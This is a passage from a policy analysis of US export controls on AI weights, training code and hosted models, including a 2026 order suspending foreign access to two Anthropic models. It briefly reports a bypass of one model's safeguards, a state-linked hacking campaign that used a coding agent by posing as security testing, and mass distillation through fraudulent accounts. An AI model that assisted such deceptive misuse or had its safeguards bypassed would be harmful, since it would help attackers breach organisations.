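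BIS also tried to stop developers from avoiding the threshold by training a small model on the output of a large one. If more than 10 per cent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to count the operations that generated the data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. For example, a company might train a small model with 2 × 10^25 operations, 30 per cent of them on unpublished text from its own secret model, which took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. The small model would count as more than 1.4 × 10^26 operations and need a licence. If the share were 8 per cent, it would count as 2 × 10^25 and not need one.

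This stopped a company from exporting a compact copy of a controlled model. But on a plain reading, it also covered a closed model small enough to run on a phone, if the developer had trained it mostly on a large model's answers. The developer would have needed a licence to let users in Brazil download an app containing the model, even if better models were free online. A company that trained on the answers of another company's closed model would have had to count training operations that the other company kept secret.

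### The exclusion of open-weight models

BIS explicitly excluded open-weight models, although published material was already outside the EAR, and defended the exclusion at length. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open-weight models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now". With published weights, small research groups could study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies could build products, such as translation software, that the large developers had not made.

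BIS relied partly on a July 2024 report on open-weight models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare the risks of open models with those of closed models and existing technology, and act if the risks grew. BIS repeated the commitment to monitor these risks.

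The main objection to exempting open weights is that BIS's reasons for controlling closed weights apply even more strongly to open ones. BIS feared that one diverted copy would give a terrorist group permanent access to a model, and publication gives everyone that access. An American developer would probably have been refused a licence to send its weights to one carefully checked company in Brazil, but could have posted them online for anyone to download. The 2015 proposal on hacking tools had a similar fault, since it would have required a licence to report a bug privately but not to publish it.

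Few companies would have published a model's weights just to avoid needing a licence, because that means giving away an expensive product. The exclusion mattered more for developers that wanted to publish anyway, because the rule included no step for officials to examine a dangerous model before its release. BIS could have written an exception to the exclusion for published material, as it had for gun files, but requiring a licence to publish would have invited a First Amendment challenge.

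Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign company that trained a large model on American-designed chips needed a licence to sell the weights privately in most of the world, but could publish them without one. This made the exclusion for published weights even stranger, because it gave foreign companies a reason to release their models openly, to the extent that they took the rule seriously.

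By the time the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in 2026, the strongest open-weight models were Chinese and trailed the best closed models by months. That weakens BIS's judgment that open models posed less risk because they were less capable, but it also weakens the case for ending the exclusion. BIS could have claimed authority over Kimi K3 only by proving that Moonshot had trained it on chips subject to the EAR and used enough computing, and it could not have recalled the copies that people had downloaded. Requiring a licence to publish weights would mainly have restricted American developers, whose users could have switched to Chinese models.

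A model like Kimi K3 would also have exposed the flaw in the comparison with published models. Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, with about 3 × 10^24 operations by BIS's formula. Unless matching Kimi K3 took more than 33 times as many, F would have stayed below 10^26, and American companies would have needed licences to export closed models weaker than one that anyone could download from China.

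On balance, the exclusion was the better choice in 2025, when no known open-weight model had reached the threshold. The case for reviewing the most dangerous models before publication has become stronger since then, but an export rule is a poor way to do it, because a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands is dangerous whether or not the file crosses a border.

### The rescission

The control on model weights was never enforced. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the head of BIS told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised a formal notice and a replacement. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, BIS also issued three guidance documents, all about chips.

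Morrison Foerster links BIS's decision to drop the rule to protests from industry and American allies. They had much more to object to in the rest of the rule, which capped the computing power that most countries could import, than in the weights control, which probably affected few companies. It is hard to say whether the weights control overreached, because BIS dropped it along with the caps and no exporter had to apply for a licence under it. Its treatment of small models trained on a large model's answers suggests that it would have overreached in places.

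The formal notice took another eighteen months. Until then the entry stayed in the regulations, and companies had to rely on an announcement that contradicted the published text. Morrison Foerster notes particular uncertainty about parts of the rule that had written BIS's older guidance into law. In National Law Review's view, the rescission also reopened the gap for Chinese companies that rented chips to train models.

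On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the rule, which it confirmed it had never enforced. Morrison Foerster reports that the rescission removed entry 4E091 and several licence exceptions. Without that entry, the foreign direct product rule for weights no longer applies to anything. BIS kept two provisions on chips. One is a licence exception that lets private companies outside the embargoed countries receive advanced chips to develop, make or store such products. The other extends US jurisdiction to foreign-made advanced chips wherever they are going, though exporters need a licence only for some destinations. BIS closed part of the gap for rented chips with a separate limit on remote computing.

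Unpublished weights are still subject to the EAR. Without their own entry, they are probably EAR99 in most cases, so a company needs a licence mainly to export them to embargoed countries, to recipients on the Entity List or for prohibited uses. BIS can also require a licence by letter, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June 2026. At that time, 4E091 was still in the regulations, but officials had promised not to enforce it.

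## Training code, frameworks and open-source tools

When BIS imposed export controls on model weights in 2025, it did not control training code because it thought a rival with the code would still need thousands of advanced chips. That reasoning weakens as better methods let developers use fewer chips. The pressure to control code therefore depends largely on how much computing those methods save and how long a company can keep them secret.

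### How much computing better methods save

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by how much less computing is needed each year to train a model to a fixed score, and their estimates differ widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the computing needed halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the yearly factor at 16 to 60 for 2023 to 2025, also counting the training that follows a model's initial phase. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, and says the evidence "looks pretty shoddy".

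These differences become large within a few years. BIS's threshold of 10^26 operations was equivalent to about 30,000 H100 chips running for three months. After three years of threefold annual savings, a developer could train an equally capable model in the same time with about 1,100 chips. With tenfold annual savings, it would need 30. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments would have to keep lowering any computing threshold, and that such thresholds would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model. This is the best technical argument for extending controls from weights and chips to methods.

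The argument is weaker for the most capable models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, came from computing power, methods shared across the field, the company that made it, and anything else about the model.

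They measured performance as the odds of a correct answer, which is the share of answers a model gets right divided by the share it gets wrong. On their figures, ten times as much computing multiplies the odds by about 2.2. Shared methods improved over the period by the equivalent of 7.5 times as much computing, which doubles the odds. But the computing used for the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold, which multiplies the odds by about 19. A model that started with 20 per cent of answers correct would reach 33 per cent with the better methods alone, and 82 per cent with the extra computing alone.

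Methods mattered much more for small models. Among the major developers, the computing needed to reach one low score fell 50-fold. Microsoft got as much from its computing as a typical small developer would have got from 61 times as much. For DeepSeek, famous for its efficiency, the multiple was only 2.3. The company figures also reflect good datasets and training on a stronger model's answers, so they overstate what a rival would gain from the code alone.

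In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which methods produced the savings by removing improvements from a small model one at a time. Most had each saved less than half the computing. The team attributed 88 per cent of the savings they could explain up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One was the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. The other was a better rule for balancing a model's size against its amount of training data, which DeepMind published in 2022. Both save more when the developer has more computing. The exact share is doubtful because, as Epoch AI points out, the team extrapolated to models that took about 100,000 times as much computing as its largest experiments.

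If these findings are roughly right, BIS's reasoning is fairly sound when the aim is to keep the best American models ahead, since a rival with few chips gains less from the most valuable methods. It is weak when the aim is to stop a particular dangerous ability from spreading, because the computing power needed for any fixed ability keeps falling. But much of that fall comes from published work, which a control on secret code would not affect.

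### How long a method stays secret

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the think tank RAND, that a stolen method can be worth more than stolen weights because the thief can use it in every later model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole the technique before it was published could have made every language model they trained more useful, but would still have needed chips, data and engineers to train those models.

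They expect such an advantage to last anywhere from weeks to years. The best-known cases are closer to the short end, since rivals know where to put their effort once a company has shown that something works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes using several times less computing power.

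Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* argues that AI companies probably don't have many important secrets, because open-weight models are not far behind despite less computing power and worse data. The essay estimates that inside information from an AI company is about as useful as seeing all semi-public information, including rumours, from two and a half months in the future. This is a guess, but the author reports that the median estimate among company staff he asked was similar.

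These examples probably understate how long some secrets last, because they include only secrets that became known. OpenAI had to reveal that its reasoning model existed in order to sell it, but a way of cleaning data may leave no visible trace in the product.

Still, an export rule can take longer to come into force than a lead of a few months lasts. BIS took ten months to implement the Wassenaar agreement on gate-all-around design software, so a control-list entry for one named training method could easily take effect after the method was widely known. An entry for all unpublished training code would avoid that delay, but it would cover most of what engineers at an AI company write.

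A control on methods would also be much harder to comply with than a control on weights. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who heard from experts that an important idea could leak through an overheard phone call, recommend limiting how many people know a whole method. Their strictest security levels involve isolated buildings and restrictions on researchers' travel, which they expect to slow research.

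The deemed-export rule would add to the burden. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad. Fewer would need licences, because many are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule does not cover. But a company would have to check everyone's status and keep those who need licences out of ordinary code reviews until BIS had decided on their applications. BIS avoided this problem in its rule on weights by exempting most permanent employees, and it could do the same for code.

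### Telling AI code from other code

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that AI has no distinct software or hardware component that a government could restrict without also impeding ordinary computing. They say AI systems differ from other software in what they learn from data, so controls should focus on training data, especially personal data that armies could use to find targets.

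Most of the code used to train AI models also has other uses. Training consists mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and engineers use the same routines to forecast weather and test bridge designs.

| Part of the training software | What it does | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical library | Multiplies tables of numbers quickly | Weather forecasting, engineering, finance |
| Framework, such as PyTorch | Builds a model and calculates adjustments to its weights | Medical scans, translation, teaching |
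| Distributed-training library, such as DeepSpeed | Divides a large model among many chips | Few beyond large models |
| Training recipe | Sets the mix of data, the model's size and the stages of training | Almost none |

A control on frameworks would therefore affect hospitals and universities as well as AI laboratories. A government that wanted to close every gap in its controls might still try it, because frameworks load the model weights and American officials once controlled programs that only had an interface for adding encryption.

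The claim is less convincing for the last two rows. Microsoft wrote DeepSpeed for models that are too large for one chip. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory for each weight, including the weight itself, its latest adjustment and some running averages. A model with 100 billion weights therefore needs about 1,600 gigabytes, while an Nvidia H20 holds 96. DeepSpeed divides these numbers among chips and moves them between chips as needed.

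BIS could probably describe a distributed-training library precisely enough for a list entry. But Microsoft has published such a library, and Gupta and colleagues found that Tencent used it to train Hunyuan-Large on H20s. Tencent then put its own training code on GitHub. A list entry would have had little effect on Tencent unless BIS had also removed the exclusion for published material, and even then Tencent could have kept its copy of the library.

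A secret training recipe is distinctive and unpublished, but hard to define. BIS could set a threshold for weights because a developer can calculate how much computing went into them. Training code has no such number, because an engineer can change a few settings and use the same program to train a small model on eight chips or a huge one on 30,000.

The "required" test would also be difficult to apply, because a recipe contains hundreds of choices that affect one another, and even the company may not know which of them explain a model's performance. Mertens and colleagues found that, after accounting for company and release date, the more efficient models got about 41 times as much from their computing as the less efficient ones. Some of that variation comes from specialisation, but the finding suggests that developers cannot reliably repeat their best results.

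### Sanctions on shared tools

Governments have already restricted the use of shared programming tools, but mainly through sanctions, which apply to people and places rather than kinds of software.

In July 2019 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions. Developers there lost access to private projects and paid services, some without a chance to download their work first, but they could still use public projects. Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive, said users could make their restricted projects public. The restriction on private projects is therefore hard to justify on security grounds, because developers could regain access to their work by making it available to everyone.

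In January 2021 GitHub announced that the US Treasury had granted it a licence to restore full service in Iran. The earlier restriction was too broad, because it mostly affected ordinary programmers and students.

The next dispute concerned RISC-V, a published standard for the basic instructions that a processor carries out. Researchers at Berkeley began it in 2010, and anyone can design a chip to the standard without paying a fee. The foundation that maintains it moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about trade restrictions. In October 2023 Reuters reported that legislators from both parties wanted the Commerce Department to limit American work on RISC-V with China. Representative Mike Gallagher proposed requiring Americans to get a licence before working on RISC-V with Chinese organisations.

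Gallagher's proposal covered collaboration because the RISC-V standard was already public. Under the proposal, Chinese companies could have kept designing RISC-V chips, while American engineers would have had less influence over the standard. The Commerce Department said in 2024 that it was reviewing the risks, but it does not appear to have made a rule.

Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, has maintainers who each review proposed changes to a part of it. In October 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer, removed about a dozen people with Russian connections from the official list of maintainers, citing unspecified compliance requirements. Another developer later explained that the problem was that they worked for companies under US sanctions. Linus Torvalds, the project's founder, supported the removals. The people removed could still download and modify Linux, and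 their earlier contributions stayed in it.

BIS put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but Huawei's engineers kept contributing to open-source projects because the list does not restrict published code. Treasury sanctions can go further and forbid Americans to deal with a company at all.

PyTorch could face the same problem, because the Linux Foundation has overseen it since 2022. If the Treasury put full sanctions on a Chinese AI company, the project might have to stop working with that company's engineers. The project would then lose their contributions, but the company would lose little because its engineers could still use PyTorch.

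### Proposals that would have gone further

Some people who worry about advanced AI want governments to protect methods as well as weights. The 2024 Situational Awareness essay *Lock Down the Labs* names "algorithmic secrets" and model weights as the two assets that American laboratories must guard. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that governments and developers may need to restrict publication of the most dangerous methods. Wording used in Congress has sometimes been broader.

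Representative Michael McCaul introduced the ENFORCE Act in May 2024. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *ENFORCE Act* (2024), defined an AI system as "any software or hardware implementation of artificial intelligence", including its weights. It would have let officials control only "covered" systems, meaning those that could seriously threaten national security, for example by helping people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. But it would also have let them require licences for Americans' work in support of such a system's design or development. Officials could have used that power against someone who supplied training code or advice, even if the code was not subject to the EAR.

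McCaul said the bill would let BIS control closed systems without affecting open-source models, according to MeriTalk. But the text as introduced had no exemption for open models. The ACLU and other civil liberties groups objected in a letter (ACLU et al., 2024) that the Commerce Department could use the bill to ban the online publication of AI systems. They had a good point, since McCaul's assurance would not have bound a later administration.

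The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024. LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024) lists no later action, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

**The Hawley bill.** Senator Josh Hawley introduced a far broader bill that same month, after the success of DeepSeek's models. The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology and exports to China of any technology or intellectual property that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. Its definition of AI included any automated system that uses computation to "determine outcomes", which would cover spreadsheets and thermostats. Its list of technology included operating systems, hard drives and cloud services made for running AI.

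The bill had no exemption for published work. An American who posted a change to PyTorch might have been treated as exporting technology to China, and one who downloaded DeepSeek's weights as importing it. The bill would also have barred Americans from doing AI research with any Chinese university or company, or from passing on information about such research. The research ban carried fines of up to $100 million for organisations and $1 million for individuals.

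Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, warned that the bill could damage American technical leadership. The bill made no progress beyond its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, according to WTFVote's tracking page, *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025).

**The "critical software" threat.** On 10 October 2025 President Trump announced that he would control exports of "any and all critical software" from 1 November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Announces Additional 100% China Tariff, Tech Controls* (2025). He did not define the term. He was responding to new Chinese restrictions on rare earths (Fortune, 2025), and he also threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. Reuters later reported that officials were considering limits on foreign products that contained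 American software or were made with it, which could have covered products from laptops to jet engines. The two governments reached a truce at the end of October, and the software controls never took effect. Like the letters on chip-design software that spring, the threat was mainly a bargaining tool.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let BIS control the use of an item over a network by people abroad, as well as the item's export. Legislators were mostly concerned with rented chips, but Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that the bill also covers software and technology if their use could pose a serious risk. The bill would not put any training program on the control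 list, but if BIS did, it could then also require a licence for a foreign company to run the program on an American server. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still urging the bill's passage on 25 June.

There is pressure to control more than weights, some of it from people who would cover almost any software. The United States has not yet added training code to its control list, though China has moved to control some training technology. The US proposals also did not grow out of the control on weights in the way the spreading theory predicts. McCaul introduced his bill before BIS had controlled weights, Hawley was reacting to a Chinese model, and Trump was reacting to China's export controls on rare earths.

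### Trade secrets and the Ding case

American companies can already protect secret training code under trade-secret law, which *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as the default protection for algorithms and source code. The law covers information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner has taken reasonable precautions to keep secret. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made stealing trade secrets a federal crime, with heavier penalties when the thief intends to benefit a foreign government.

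Prosecutors used that law against Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. Starting in May 2022, he copied material from Google's internal files into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. In about a year he took more than 1,000 files describing Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one machine for training models. During this time Ding discussed a senior job at one Chinese technology company and founded another. Google noticed further uploads in December 2023 and questioned him. Later that month it learned that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing, and a search of his network activity revealed the earlier copying.

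Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 and added economic espionage charges in 2025. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison, and each theft count up to 10.

Google decided what to keep secret, and prosecutors had to prove that it had kept the code secret and that Ding knew he was stealing. They did not have to show that the code met a technical definition on an export list. Trade-secret law also lets a company share code with its own foreign engineers, and it lets anyone work out a method independently or by studying a product they obtained honestly. It therefore restricts researchers much less than a licence requirement would.

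Trade-secret law has serious gaps as a security measure. Ding's files had been outside Google's control for over a year before anyone acted, and a conviction cannot retrieve copies. Courts can do little about a thief who stays in China. An export rule would have the same difficulties with theft, because someone willing to steal code is unlikely to apply for an export licence. The important difference is that an export control could stop an American company from choosing to sell its training code to a Chinese laboratory or use it at a branch in Beijing, and trade-secret law cannot. So far, leading American developers have had strong commercial reasons not to do either, which makes this gap less urgent.

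The secrecy also hurts the public, because outsiders cannot see the code to check how a company trained a model or whether it took proper care. A company that publishes its code can lose its protection.

### The current status of training code and PyTorch

Unpublished training code in the United States is subject to the EAR but has no entry of its own on the control list. Entry 4D090, which BIS created with its chip controls in 2022, covers software specially designed for developing or producing certain AI computers. Ordinary training code runs on those computers but is not designed for developing or producing them, so it is probably EAR99 in most cases, as unpublished weights now are. A company can then send it to a foreign customer or show it to a foreign employee without a licence, unless an embargo, a listed recipient or a prohibited use is involved. Code that contains other listed technology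 could need a licence more often.

National Security Policy Center (2025) notes that the catch-all rules can, in theory, also require a licence for training software when the exporter knows of a military use. It considers such knowledge nearly impossible to prove from the code or the weights. That is probably true, but a company that sells and supports training software leaves other evidence. In the Cadence case, emails and delivery records showed what the sales staff knew about their customer.

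PyTorch is outside the EAR because its developers have published it. A Chinese military university can download it without anyone in the United States breaking the export rules. But if a company modifies PyTorch and does not publish its version, the new code is subject to the EAR, like other unpublished software.

BIS could restrict exports of code that a company keeps secret without adding an entry to the control list, by sending the company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence. A similar letter for PyTorch would have no legal basis, because the public version is not subject to the EAR. To control it, BIS would first have to write another exception to the rule that excludes published material from the EAR, as it did for files used to make guns.

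## Hosted models and remote computing in 2026

BIS had long treated cloud computing and hosted software as services outside the EAR, but in 2026 the US government restricted such remote use twice. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its models, then withdrew the order 18 days later. In November BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The November rule is on firmer legal ground because it still controls the export of chips.

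### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had recently released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking, and offered Mythos 5, a related model, mainly to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern.

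Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, because an internet address gives a user's rough location but not their nationality. Within hours the company switched off both models for everyone and left its other models running. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the full shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It did make the order affect American customers. But Anthropic would have broken the order each time it mistook a foreign user for an American, so it had few safe alternatives.

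Bloomberg published the "is informed" letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review reports that the letter required a licence to send the models out of the United States or to release them to a foreign national. The letter used the EAR's definition of a foreign national, which includes anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful resident and any organisation not incorporated in the United States.

Commerce cited two legal authorities, and neither fits the order well. Section 744.22 of the EAR restricts exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It could support a letter about a Chinese intelligence agency, but not easily one that also blocked civilian users in countries such as Norway. The letter did not identify any military-intelligence use of the models. Officials could defend the order's breadth by pointing out that a hostile agency can open an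 account in any country under a false name, but the agency could also evade the order by posing as an American.

The other authority was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies. It includes informing a person that a licence is required as one way to impose these controls, which supports the government's position. But the section applies to technologies that officials have already identified through a process with public comment, and nothing public shows that they had put Anthropic's models through that process.

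BIS has often used these letters to restrict chip exports to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented, because it covered all foreign nationals and applied to models that had previously needed no licence.

### The reasons for the order

Officials acted after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that the weakness was serious and that the administration issued the order as a last resort, after Anthropic refused its request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

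Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models had the same abilities. It also argued that no company can make perfect safeguards, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by the leading developers. It did not object to the government's power to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to create a fair and transparent process for using that power.

The government published no evidence, so outsiders could not judge how serious the weakness was. But the general worry was well founded. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

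The group could use the model as a customer, so it did not need to steal the weights, and a control on weights would not have stopped it. This is the best argument for controlling access. It is a weaker argument for excluding people by nationality, because the group got the agent's help by pretending to do defensive security testing, and people willing to do that would also lie about their citizenship.

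Foreign hackers could not have fully replaced the leading American models. The strongest open-weight alternative that summer was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski report tests by British and American government institutes in which Kimi K3 took over a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting browser flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe result, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them than these figures suggest. A ban on foreign access could still have denied attackers useful help for a while, but it also denied the models to foreign companies that wanted to find and fix their own flaws.

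Some people suspected the government of punishing Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities, and that the defence secretary publicly celebrated the June order.

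On 27 August a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's label and ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Her ruling did not concern the export order and does not prove that the order was retaliation. But "is informed" letters make suspicions of retaliation hard to answer, because officials need not explain publicly why they wrote to one company and not its competitors.

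### Partial release and withdrawal

The shutdown affected some of the US government's allies. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while evaluating them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. Few online services record users' nationalities, and collecting them would mean asking hundreds of millions of people for identity documents.

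News of a partial release came on 26 June. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" to let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. He removed the licence requirement for a list of organisations, which Reddie describes as major American companies and government agencies, and for their foreign employees. He also removed it for Anthropic's foreign employees, who could then work on the model again. Fable 5, which had far more users, stayed offline.

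Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after a review. Anthropic said it would bring Fable 5 back gradually and had clearance to release Mythos 5 to US organisations. It also promised to coordinate with the government before giving Mythos 5 to more domestic and international partners, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

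The formal control had therefore ended, but officials still had a say in which foreign organisations could use Mythos 5 and had published no criteria for deciding. Congress had not set up the kind of review that Anthropic said it wanted, and no similar order against another company's hosted model had become public by early December. But "is informed" letters are confidential, so the absence of news is weak evidence that officials sent no others.

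The order overreached. It stopped British safety testers and Canadian programmers from using the models, although the government had given no security reason to stop either group. Officials dropped it within three weeks. It may still have achieved something if, as Lutnick's wording suggests, it pushed Anthropic to improve its safeguards. In that case, officials used an export rule to force a recall, and American law has no dedicated procedure for recalling an AI model.

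The order also gave other countries a reason to rely less on American models. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the United States has shown it can withdraw that access in days. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run more models on their own computers and keep open-weight models in reserve. Few countries can train a leading model themselves, since the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for advanced AI. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so some allies could turn to Chinese developers because of an order meant to protect American security.

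### Whether using a model is an export

The June order raised the legal question of whether a provider exports anything when a foreigner asks a hosted model something and reads the reply. No court has answered it. The answer depends partly on what the government is trying to control, and Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

| Object of the control | Who would need permission | Main difficulty |
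|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Customers never receive them |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive controlled technical information | Officials must identify the listed item that an answer helps someone make or use |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS has treated remote use as a service |

The weights are the easiest case, because letting an Anthropic engineer from India work on them directly is probably a release of technology. A licence requirement could therefore cover many of the company's researchers. Rozenshtein points out that it might exclude some of the people needed to fix the safeguards.

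Customers are a much harder case for the government. BIS decided in 2016 that an inspection counts as a release only if it reveals technology or source code. It explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not one. Fable 5's users see none of its weights, architecture or code. According to Harvard Law Review, it would therefore be a considerable stretch to call the model's reply a release of the model.

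The deemed-export rule supports this view because it excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes slowly and with difficulty reconstruct something like the source code from it. By analogy, the fact that someone could learn about a model from its answers should not make every answer a release. The analogy applies only to foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code to another country is an ordinary export.

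For users abroad, the better precedent is BIS's advice on cloud computing and hosted software. BIS could change its position because it gave that advice in advisory opinions. But companies had built their businesses on the position for 17 years, and the government reversed it for one company in a private letter without explaining why.

The House of Representatives seems to have read the law the same way. In January it voted for the Remote Access Security Act, and Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that existing law did not cover remote use. The vote is not conclusive evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that officials already have.

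### Distillation and dangerous answers

The government's best reply is that a laboratory can acquire some of a hosted model's abilities without its weights through distillation, or training on the model's answers. Commerce has not published its legal reasoning, but the Harvard Law Review expects it to argue that access allowing distillation amounts to release.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it has a commercial interest in treating copying by its rivals as a security problem.

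If the average answer had 2,000 tokens, the answers from 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. They could not replace ordinary training data, but developers use this kind of material late in training, when a fairly small number of good examples can teach a model to work through problems or use tools. Distillation can therefore transfer useful abilities, though much less than a copy of the weights would.

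Distillation also takes an organised effort, because nobody could rebuild Fable 5 from the answers one ordinary foreign customer receives. A rule aimed at distillation would limit the number of questions a customer can ask, or require providers to look for groups of linked accounts. Restricting access by nationality is a poor substitute, because the companies Anthropic accused had used fraudulent accounts to get in. The public explanations of the June order were also about hacking and did not obviously involve distillation.

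Some of a model's answers could be exports even if using the model is not. A detailed explanation of how to develop an exploit, for example, might count as controlled technology, and the user clearly receives it. Rozenshtein finds this argument plausible. But Harvard Law Review objects that Commerce's letter named two models without identifying any controlled items that their answers would help develop, and that it restricted answers that did not yet exist.

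To defend a ban on all foreign use, the government would need to show that Anthropic's filters could not keep controlled information out of the answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could do this. If they could, a licence requirement for the dangerous category would have been enough, and nearly all foreign customers could have continued as before.

Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software, because so many people had access to the models. This argument seems weak because Anthropic had published neither the weights nor the code, and selling access to a service does not put the software behind it in the public domain.

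The Treasury's sanctions powers come closer to covering a service. Its sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, which is evidence that the government can write such a rule. But the underlying statute protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Sanctions also normally target named countries, companies or people, so using them to restrict every foreigner would be very unusual.

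### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

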